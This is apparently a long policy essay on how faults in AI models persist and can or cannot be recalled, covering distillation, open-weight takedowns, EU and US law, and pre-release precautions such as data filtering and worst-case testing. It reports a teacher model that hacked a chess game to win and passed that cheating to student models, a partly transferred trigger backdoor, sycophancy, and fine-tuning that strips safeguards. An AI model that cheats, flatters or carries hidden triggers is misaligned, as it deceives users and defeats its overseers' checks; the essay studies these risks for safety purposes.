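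Researchers still disagree about what carries the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that the trait shifts the teacher's numbers in essentially arbitrary ways, which only a model with very similar internal structures can trace to the trait. That would explain why shuffling the numbers removed the effect in earlier experiments. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only their frequencies, 40 to 92 per cent of the effect survived in Pythia models, and 5 to 36 per cent in a second model family.

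Three of the original researchers also worked on *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), which reports the transfer of behaviour more worrying than a favourite animal. The team adjusted a teacher so that it cheated in a chess game it could win only by hacking. A student trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the unmodified model. Another student partly acquired a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. It answered in French to 23.5 per cent of prompts containing a woman's name and to none containing a man's.

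The students never matched their teachers, and both learned from probabilities, either alongside plain text or in place of it. Each student also started from the same model as its teacher. The hidden route therefore matters most to a developer who trains a new version on answers from a faulty model that shares its starting model, and less to a company that copies a competitor's model through an API.

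### Correcting a teacher after someone has saved its answers

Suppose a software company wants a summariser small enough to run on a phone. On 10 March it sends 50,000 letters to the model that leaves out drug allergies, and it saves the summaries. The developer publishes repaired weights on 1 June. In September the company trains its small model on the summaries it saved in March, and the small model learns to leave out allergies too.

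A developer's corrections don't change outputs that people have already saved. A new system prompt, a filter or a rollback affects only future answers, and retiring the model only stops people from collecting more. For example, anyone who saved GPT-4o's answers while it was sycophantic in April 2025 could still train a model on them.

If the company has kept the letters, it can replace the summaries by sending the letters to the repaired model. Filtering is harder because the fault is an omission, so there is no forbidden word to search for and someone has to compare each summary with its letter. Replacing most of the bad summaries may not be enough, given how few censored answers were needed in the Taiwan experiment. If the company has also shared its file, other people's student models can acquire the fault even after the company has repaired its own.

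OpenAI documented a mild case of this in its own models in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). A reward signal for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality had favoured answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and the habit spread to answers given without that personality. OpenAI also reuses some answers that its models generate during training as examples for later fine-tuning, which can strengthen a habit.

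OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples with the words. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to the prompt in Codex, its programming tool, to suppress the mentions.

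This is good evidence that a habit can outlast the correction of its source, but weaker evidence about the role of saved answers, because OpenAI did not measure how much they contributed. The faulty reward signal may also have affected GPT-5.5 directly.

### Copying through an API

A company can distil a competitor's model with the same techniques. OpenAI's terms generally prohibit customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions. A developer knows which students it has distilled from its own model and can retrain them, but it can't retrain a student that another company trained in secret.

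In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts. One request for expert data analysis is ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. Anthropic also uses classifiers to look for attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It compared internet addresses, payment methods and other request data to identify the company responsible. It says some of this information matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

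Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was still watching the MiniMax campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to the new version. If that is right, MiniMax's saved data mixed answers from at least two versions of Claude, and a correction to the newer one would have affected only part of that data.

The accusations have since grown. In September, Anthropic named seven Chinese companies and attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' conversations to Claude and trained on the replies. This traffic is probably harder to spot, because real customers wrote the questions.

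These claims are difficult to check. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, which covers similar allegations involving OpenAI, notes that nobody has independently published the server logs, account records or training data. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Anthropic also has its own interests, since it competes with the companies it accuses and used the accusations in its February statement to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

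The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the companies learned. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls DeepSeek's share "quite small" and the effect of the three campaigns "very mixed". It describes most distillation as fairly benign work, such as using a model to clean up existing data. Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers. Grading could pass on faults too, since a grader that favours flattery would reward a student model for flattering even if the student never saw the grader's own writing.

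The US government's account also has an error. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Those two models came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but then their dates are wrong. The error makes the advisory's details less reliable but doesn't refute the broader accusation.

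Detection can limit future copying but can't retrieve answers that someone has already saved. Anthropic said in October that new safeguards had cut the reasoning extracted from Claude by 90 to 99 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. That estimate can cover only the extraction Anthropic detects. One of its measures does limit the use of saved material. On several recent models, Anthropic encrypts the model's reasoning so that only the account that created it, or a linked one, can use it in a later request. A copier who is banned can't use that reasoning from a new account, but the ordinary answers remain readable.

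The three agencies also recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, to make the data less useful. This would deliberately introduce faults into student models that the provider can't correct. An honest customer mistaken for a copier could also get worse answers, even from a pinned snapshot.

### Whether faults have spread between companies

There is only very weak public evidence that distillation has spread a specific fault from one company's commercial model to another's. Accusations of distillation concern how many answers companies collected and which skills they wanted, but don't trace a fault between models.

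The agencies' advisory alleges that Moonshot used GPT-4o data to train its Kimi-K2 model. If some of that data came from a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, Kimi-K2 might have learned to flatter users, and retiring GPT-4o wouldn't change that. But the advisory doesn't identify the version. Even if Kimi-K2 flattered its users, that wouldn't prove it learned to do so from GPT-4o, because Moonshot could have produced the same fault independently, for example by training on users' ratings as OpenAI did.

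Training the same student model with and without the teacher's answers and comparing the results would be a convincing test of whether a trait came from the teacher. Researchers can do this with small models and traits they have implanted, but only the company that trained a commercial student is likely to have the data needed to test it this way. DeepSeek's distilled models are a rare case in which outsiders know the teacher, R1, and can examine the students, which picked up almost none of R1's censorship.

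## Withdrawal and recall of released weights

A developer that finds a serious fault in a model it has published can stop supplying the model or try to get existing copies out of use. The EU's AI Act calls these withdrawal and recall, respectively. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to keep an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. It defines recall as any measure that aims to get a system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it.

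If the developer deletes the download page for the clinic's model, it has begun to withdraw the model, but the clinic's copy is unaffected. A recall would aim to make the clinic stop using that copy.

Deleting the page may not complete the withdrawal, because the supply chain of an open-weight model includes everyone who has uploaded a copy and every company that sells access to one. But the Act counts only supply "in the course of a commercial activity", so a hobbyist's free copy may fall outside the definition.

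The legal meaning of recall is narrower than the everyday one because it covers only systems supplied to "deployers", a term the Act does not apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The Act also defines both withdrawal and recall by what a measure aims to do, so a developer could carry out a legal recall without taking any copy out of use.

Recalls of ordinary products are rarely complete either. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission reported in 2017 that companies had dealt with about 65 per cent of recalled units overall, but only about 6 per cent of those that consumers already owned. Recalls worked much better for goods still in warehouses and shops. A developer can usually find the companies that host its model, as a manufacturer can find shops, but the clinic, like a family with a recalled cot, may never hear about the problem.

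A released model is harder to recall than a cot in some ways. Its weights can be copied in minutes and don't wear out. A cot maker knows how many cots it sold, but the publisher of open weights can't count the copies, so it can't calculate a recall's completion rate.

### What happened after four takedowns

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers in Beijing published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and deleted it within hours. The team said it had "accidentally missed" a required safety test, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, which relays a report by The Information. Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve a model before release.

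404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people downloaded the weights in those few hours and uploaded them again to GitHub and Hugging Face. Hugging Face still listed a copy of the largest version, *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, under another user's name in 2026.

Companies also kept selling access. OctoAI, which ran models for other businesses, launched WizardLM-2 just as Microsoft was removing it. In *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, OctoAI invited customers to try the model, which it listed as "experimental" under the name mixtral-8x22b-finetuned. Someone checking whether hosts had dropped WizardLM-2 could easily have missed it.

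OpenRouter passes requests to many hosts, and its *WizardLM-2 8x22B* shows that none of them has served the model since 18 November 2026, 31 months after Microsoft took it down. OpenRouter gives no reason, but the model's age is a more likely explanation than Microsoft's decision in 2024.

404 Media judged that WizardLM-2 could effectively never be removed from the internet. The surviving copies support that, but the case doesn't show what a determined company could have achieved. Microsoft deleted the model because the company had skipped a test, not because anyone had found a dangerous fault, so it had little reason to pursue the copies. It also probably had no legal basis for demanding their removal, because it had released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which irrevocably permits copying and sharing.

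In late August 2024, Runway, one of the companies behind the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, deleted the model's Hugging Face page. The model had been public for almost two years, and Runway gave no public explanation. Programs that fetched the model from that page stopped working, except on machines that had already saved the files. Users soon uploaded the same weights to a new page, and developers could fix a broken program by changing the model name it requested.

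Google took a narrower step with its open-weight Gemma models. In autumn 2025 US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained to the company that Gemma had invented an allegation of sexual misconduct against her. Within days, in early November, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its web tool for trying out models, saying it had never intended Gemma to answer factual questions from the general public. Google kept Gemma available through its API and left the weights online, so people could still ask it such questions, including on their own computers.

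A takedown in July 2026 is poorly documented. 0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, an anonymous news digest, reports that Microsoft removed the pages of a small family of image models. People responded by sharing copies and advising one another to back up the code. The digest gives no reason for the removal. If the account is right, it resembles the WizardLM-2 case, except that users now expected to need their own backups.

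### How many copies a takedown would have to reach

These cases involved well-known developers, and copies of an obscure model might be easier to remove. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), from the AI security company 10a Labs, counted models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safety training. It found 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed versions, or about 2.4 for each original.

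The compressed versions are unevenly distributed. One maker's 192 models account for about 1,800 of them, or more than nine each. The other originals have about two each, and some presumably have none. Deleting an original that has none might remove the only public copy. People sought out these models because the safeguards were gone, so ordinary models may attract fewer copies, or more if they are popular.

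10a Labs concludes that models persist whether or not someone deletes the original. That is a reasonable inference from how widely the copies have spread, although it rests on counts of copies, not on tracking models after a deletion. Three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed versions, so Hugging Face could remove about half of them by closing those accounts. One of the three, which had uploaded 936, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, for reasons the company doesn't give. But anyone who has kept the originals can compress them again and upload them from a new account.

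### Who can still act

Once others hold the weights, the developer depends on organisations that control some of the copies.

| Who | What they can do | What they can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Repository, such as Hugging Face | Delete pages and close accounts | Saved files and copies shared elsewhere |
| Inference host, which sells answers from the model | Stop serving it, or filter its answers | Other hosts and private copies |
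| Cloud company | Close the account of a customer who runs it on rented servers | Computers it doesn't own |
| Licence holder | Demand that people who break the terms stop | People who comply, and people it can't identify |
| Deployer, such as the clinic | Replace or delete its own copy | Everyone else's copies |

A repository can act on copies that the developer didn't upload only if it finds them. A program can spot exact duplicates by comparing files, but a quantized version has different files and may have a different name. NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that studied open weights in 2024, also notes that weights can be shared without a repository. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a system in which users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there was no single server to remove it from.

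NTIA expects legal demands such as takedown requests to work better on large or heavily used models, which are more likely to run in commercial data centres. But the largest version of WizardLM-2, which was too big for most home computers, stayed on sale for over two years. Hosts can remove a large model from most people's reach, but they need a reason to do it. A cloud company may not know which model a customer is running on a rented server.

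The licence determines what the developer can demand. Microsoft had given up most of its leverage by choosing Apache 2.0. Under Google's stricter Gemma terms, Google can terminate the licence of anyone who breaks them, and that person must then delete every copy. Stable Diffusion 1.5's licence went further, reserving a right to restrict misuse remotely and requiring users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. But the weights contain no mechanism for remote control, and NTIA notes that such terms can be hard to enforce. Even a strict licence gives the developer little power over the clinic, because the clinic has done nothing wrong.

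A government could try to make these organisations act together. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that the US could enforce a ban on dangerous models that fail a safety assessment. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng's view that a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans because people share published weights worldwide within minutes. He replies that bad actors would need a platform such as Hugging Face or servers from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. He accepts that US law can't easily reach offshore facilities, and proposes cooperation with China to deal with them.

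His reply is strongest for models that need a data centre. It doesn't work for one like Meta's 15-gigabyte model, which a person can copy from a friend and run at home. He also compares a ban with laws against guns and copyright infringement, which reduce an activity without ending it. By that standard, a ban could achieve a good deal. The clinic and most companies would obey it, and many casual misusers would probably give up. But someone planning a serious crime would need only one surviving copy, and would have the strongest reason to look for it.

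### What the EU can require

The European Commission's text of *Article 93* of the EU AI Act allows it to ask providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, to comply with their duties under the Act, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable models and has a significant effect across the EU.

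Before making such a request, the Commission can ask for documents under Article 91. Article 92 also lets it test a model through an API or other technical means and appoint independent experts. Its AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. Under Article 93, a request to reduce a systemic risk must follow an evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern, but a withdrawal or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". A provider that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

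The Commission doesn't appear to have used Article 93 on an open-weight model yet. If it asked DeepSeek to recall R1, the company could delete its pages, publish a warning and write to the hosts it knows about, but it couldn't make Unsloth delete its copy or a university clear a shared folder. It is unclear whether the Commission would accept those efforts as a recall. Article 93 uses the word for models, but the Act defines it only for AI systems. If the same definition applies, an honest attempt could be enough.

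Article 93 is also addressed to providers, and people who copy a model often don't qualify. A provider develops a model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges. The person who re-uploaded WizardLM-2 had not developed it. The Act's separate category for distributors covers people who supply AI systems, not people who supply only a model's weights. The Commission could therefore write to Microsoft about WizardLM-2, which Microsoft stopped supplying in 2024, but might have no power under this article over the accounts that still supply it.

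Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original. The software firm that fine-tuned the clinic's model on 5,000 letters would use a tiny fraction of that. The threshold spares small firms from duties designed for large developers, but it also leaves most derivatives without a provider of their own that the Commission could send a request to.

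The Act treats finished products differently. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, a company can become the provider of such a system by putting its own name on it, by making a "substantial modification" (an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose), or by turning an ordinary system into a high-risk one. If the firm turned its letter summariser into a tool for deciding which emergency patients a hospital treats first, it would probably take on the provider's duties, including withdrawing or recalling a system that breaks the rules. Because it would know its customers, it would have a much better chance of completing a recall than the developer of the underlying weights.

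### What US export controls can reach

In June 2026 the US government used export controls, which restrict the goods and technology that may go to foreign countries or people, to shut off two hosted models. It could not have shut off open weights this way. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, inside or outside the US, access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time.

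The government did this by letter, without publishing a rule. A second letter on 26 June exempted certain "trusted partners", and Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. It isn't settled whether the law allows this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a lawsuit by a customer with employees in Canada, who argues that the directive exceeded the government's authority. The firm also notes that regulating remote access would cover a wide range of activity that these controls have historically not covered.

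The controls have much less to act on once weights are published. Khawam, writing for the legal site Lawfare, argues that they can still work, but only if they target the right "chokepoints", the places in the supply chain where a few companies control access. A rule on downloading the weights would be a poor choice because the files are already abroad.

The US government's main attempt to directly control model weights, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, did not cover open models. It required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the exclusion leaves most open development outside the regime. The government stopped enforcing the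 rule in May 2025 but, according to National Law Review, never formally removed it, though reviving it would not affect open-weight models.

In September, Lawfare described two options that the Trump administration was reportedly weighing against Chinese models. One was to put Moonshot on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that US companies need a licence to supply. That would make it harder for Moonshot to buy American technology for its next model, but would not remove its Kimi models from anyone's computer. The other was an executive order making US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. This would come much closer to a recall, because hosts would have to drop the models or risk a penalty.

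The second option could affect a lot of use, since Chinese models accounted for roughly 61 per cent of the text processed through OpenRouter in mid-2026, according to National Law Review. Customers using those models could lose access within days of an order, but some would probably rent servers abroad or run the weights themselves. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations, including some of the hosts that would have to carry out the recall, have opposed broad restrictions on open models.

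Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open weights. By October, Beijing had proposed new controls. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads them as a sign that Beijing could stop the outflow, not that it is about to. Such controls might keep Alibaba from publishing its next Qwen model abroad, but they could not recall the models already released.

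## Precautions that have to come before open release

Nobody can recall every copy of a published model, so a developer has to deal with faults before it publishes the weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could fine-tune these open-weight models after release, and that OpenAI could then neither add safeguards nor revoke access.

Before release, a developer can choose what the model learns, try to make its safeguards hard to remove, test what an attacker could turn it into, and let people use a hosted version first.

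### Filtering the training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict a vast collection of text. Later safety training mostly teaches the model not to reveal this knowledge, so fine-tuning can make it accessible again. If the developer removes text about a dangerous subject from the data before pretraining, an attacker has much less to recover.

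In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For the others, they removed text about biology that might help someone make a weapon. They used a language model to extract a list of terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 scientific documents on such biology, and flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms.

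The strictest filter dropped every flagged document, which was about 8 per cent of the main training text and 9 per cent of a smaller, later batch. A milder version passed the later batch's flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored those it classified as harmless. The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

The researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. A model could score 46 per cent on it by choosing the longest answer, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects barely changed.

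O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 documents. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) and 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid one of the added safeguards. A filtered model should therefore still lack this knowledge after a hobbyist fine-tunes it for a harmless purpose.

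Ten thousand steps is not a large obstacle in absolute terms, since the attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The researchers concede that a few thousand more steps would cost very little, but they think good training material might be harder to obtain, because WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. The test also favoured the filter, because its list of terms came from the same documents that the researchers used in the attack, and a developer trying to anticipate everything a weapon-maker might need has no such list.

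Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well on 1,000 biology questions when the researchers supplied a passage containing each answer. Adding a safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need much help from the model.

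Later work suggests that developers could go further by combining filtering with active suppression. Training normally adjusts the weights to make each text more predictable. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) interleaved this with adjustments in the opposite direction, to make medical knowledge harder to learn. To match an unfiltered model's predictions, an attacker then needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as after filtering alone. The largest reported comparison used a model with only one billion weights, and stronger suppression made the model somewhat worse at predicting the text it was supposed to learn.

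Researchers don't yet know how filtering works at the size of the most capable models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models, but the largest model they tested had 1.8 billion weights. Casper and colleagues leave open whether larger models, which may learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering.

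OpenAI got a much weaker result with gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets by about half. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way. After they trained both models not to refuse, the two did about equally well on biology.

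These findings probably don't conflict. Halving a dataset still leaves a model plenty of biology to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed every document that their strict filter flagged. Their models differed only in training data and safeguards, while o4-mini and gpt-oss may differ in many other ways. The gpt-oss result is good evidence that a developer's claim to have filtered its data isn't enough reassurance on its own. Casper and colleagues complain that developers often don't publish how much they removed, which makes such claims hard to compare.

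Filtering still has wide support. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), describes careful selection of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

A developer that hasn't filtered its training data, or wants a second layer of protection, can try to make its safety training survive modification. Some methods simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjust the weights to withstand it. Others use unlearning.

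These methods have performed poorly so far. Casper and colleagues found that papers proposing them often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but the best withstood only several hundred steps when other teams tested them. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge or fluency. O'Brien and colleagues' figure of 10,000 steps for filtering still needs an independent test, because it also comes from the team that built the filter, and Casper worked on both papers.

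*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It tested 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of modification, from harmless fine-tuning to deliberate attacks. Five of the models were versions of Meta's Llama 3 to which other researchers had added defences. For each combination of model and attack, the team tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test.

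Every model, including the defended ones, failed badly under at least one attack. The team scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 on how compliant, specific and convincing they were, and each model's worst score was above 0.74.

The limit on lost ability makes this finding more credible, because without it some modified models scored as very harmful but had lost too much skill to be of much use. The worst case, however, assumes an attacker who keeps trying until something works. A safeguard that fails against that attacker might still be worth having, because it could survive a law firm's fine-tuning, which can weaken safety training by accident. Hossain and colleagues also focused on whether models refuse harmful requests, so their results don't contradict the evidence that filtering can keep knowledge out of a model.

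### Testing the worst version first

If an attacker can remove a model's safeguards, the developer should find out how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI tested this before releasing gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues trained the larger model until it refused almost no unsafe requests, then used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods to improve its skills in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing power.

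OpenAI wanted to know whether the worsened model reached "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to classify dangerous abilities. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also compared the model with others already available, including its own closed model o3, which it had judged below High in both areas.

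| Tests | Worsened gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, run by OpenAI | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Best overall, but often by little |
| Biology, run with the non-profit SecureBio | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 |
| Cybersecurity | No better | Not compared |

On the hardest cybersecurity tests, which simulate attacks on a computer network, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High capability threshold in biology or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing it might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available, and OpenAI released it in August 2025.

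OpenAI was right to test a modified version of gpt-oss before release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed have appeared since. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing a modified version before release.

Some of the test's flaws make its conclusion safer. OpenAI didn't fine-tune the competing open models, so the test probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. But Wallace and colleagues concede that their training data was small and their tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. If someone later finds a better way to draw out the model's abilities, OpenAI can repeat the test but can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

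Özcan and colleagues, who work on AI policy, object that OpenAI based its decision on a "moving target", relied on its own internal framework and had no external oversight. They add that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without publishing comparable tests.

The moving-target objection to comparing a model with other models is strong. Suppose each new open model scores three points higher on a test of dangerous knowledge than the best one available. Every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the best score would have risen by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend considering the absolute level of risk as well.

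OpenAI did this by also testing gpt-oss against the High threshold, which doesn't rise when a competitor releases a better model, so Özcan and colleagues' objection applies to only half of the test. Their complaint about oversight is also a little too strong, because SecureBio helped run some of the evaluations and outside experts commented on the method. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, interpreted the results and made the decision, and it could change the threshold later.

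The threshold will matter more as models improve. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues estimated in 2026 that open-weight models were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If that continues, an open model will eventually have abilities that today's developers consider too dangerous to publish, even if it is only slightly better than the one before it.

### Hosting the model before publishing it

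A developer can also release a model in stages, first letting people use it on the developer's own servers and publishing the weights later. Until then, the developer can still correct every copy in use.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Z.AI first gave selected security partners access in controlled settings, then opened the model to more people and offered it through an API. It published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so this is partly a company's account of its own good practice. The framework doesn't cover what the partners found or whether Z.AI changed anything as a result.

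A trial is good at finding common faults but can miss rare ones. If a model makes a mistake in one conversation out of a thousand, a trial of 100,000 conversations should contain about 100 examples. If the mistake happens once in a million conversations, the same trial has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no examples. A popular model could still make that mistake every day after release.

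Someone also has to notice the mistake. The model that leaves out patients' drug allergies could go through a long trial without complaints if nobody compared its summaries with the original letters. And the clinic may have chosen a downloaded model because it can't send patients' letters to another company, in which case the trial wouldn't include the kind of work the clinic does.

The hosted model may also behave better than the published weights will. A classifier that the developer runs during the trial can hide faults that reappear when people run the model without it. A useful trial would include a period, perhaps restricted to trusted testers, with only the safeguards that the developer intends to publish.

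Misuse is even harder to observe during the trial. Ordinary API customers can't alter the weights, so the developer won't learn what attackers will do once they can. The developer could learn more by offering fine-tuning through the API, and Casper and colleagues suggest leaving the training data unrestricted in that case so that the developer sees realistic misuse. But a criminal who knows that the weights will be released has good reason to wait for them instead of experimenting where the developer is watching.

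Casper and colleagues discuss splitting a model, with some layers on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's server. The developer could then stop the model by switching off the layers on its server. The two parts have to exchange data constantly, which slows the model down, and researchers don't know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing layers.

### Faults of behaviour

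These precautions suit dangerous knowledge better than faults such as sycophancy. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data can durably keep a model ignorant of a whole scientific or engineering field, but works less well for simpler tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. It also worked poorly for some narrow scientific topics.

O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. In some earlier experiments, filtered models that had then received safety training were easier to manipulate with certain prompts.

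O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference lies in how models learn facts and tendencies. A model needs precise information to explain a laboratory technique, and only a small share of its training documents contains it. It doesn't need any particular document to be rude or agreeable. This explanation is plausible, but they offer it as speculation. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) is more hopeful and hypothesizes that its success in filtering dangerous capabilities will carry over to unwanted tendencies.

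Sycophancy would be especially hard to filter out of pretraining data. People agree with and compliment one another in all kinds of text, and a model that had never seen this would probably be bad at conversation. Filtering also wouldn't prevent faults like the one GPT-4o developed in April 2025, which OpenAI attributed largely to reward signals it introduced long after pretraining.

Training a model to resist modification doesn't help much either, because it preserves whatever behaviour the developer has instilled. If the developer has missed a tendency to flatter, the model has no safeguard against flattery to preserve. Strong resistance might make it harder for users to fine-tune the fault away, although current methods are too weak for this to matter in practice.

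Developers need to remember to test for sycophancy, and to test the ordinary version of the model rather than the worst version an attacker could make. Nobody needs to steal a model to produce flattery, and the people at risk mostly use the model as it comes. The gpt-oss model card has sections on disallowed content, jailbreaks, hallucinations and bias, but none on sycophancy, although OpenAI published it three months after explaining why GPT-4o had become sycophantic. OpenAI also wrote that gpt-oss has a personality similar to the models in ChatGPT because OpenAI used similar training methods. That was a good reason to check whether gpt-oss flatters people, though it doesn't show that it does.

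Staged release is the most promising of these precautions for behavioural faults, because users can encounter them in ordinary conversations. ChatGPT users noticed the sycophantic update within days. If OpenAI had published the updated model's weights on the day it announced the update, anyone who downloaded them could still be running them. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues recommend studying AI's effects on mental health through real-world trials with a gradual rollout, as in clinical trials of medicines.

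Such a trial can still fail if the developer measures the wrong thing, as happened in OpenAI's small trial of the April update. The developer should have people read a sample of conversations, particularly long ones and those in which a user is distressed or plainly wrong, rather than rely on users' ratings.

The developer also has to publish the same weights it tried out. GPT-4o had been in public use for almost a year by April 2025, but OpenAI had learned little from that use about how a new reward signal would affect the model.

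## The argument that open release cannot be undone

Careful testing and staged release take time and sometimes lose a developer customers. The usual reason for accepting these drawbacks is that nobody can undo the publication of a model's weights. Whether that is true depends on what counts as undoing a release, and it matters more for some faults in a model than for others.

### Four meanings of "undo"

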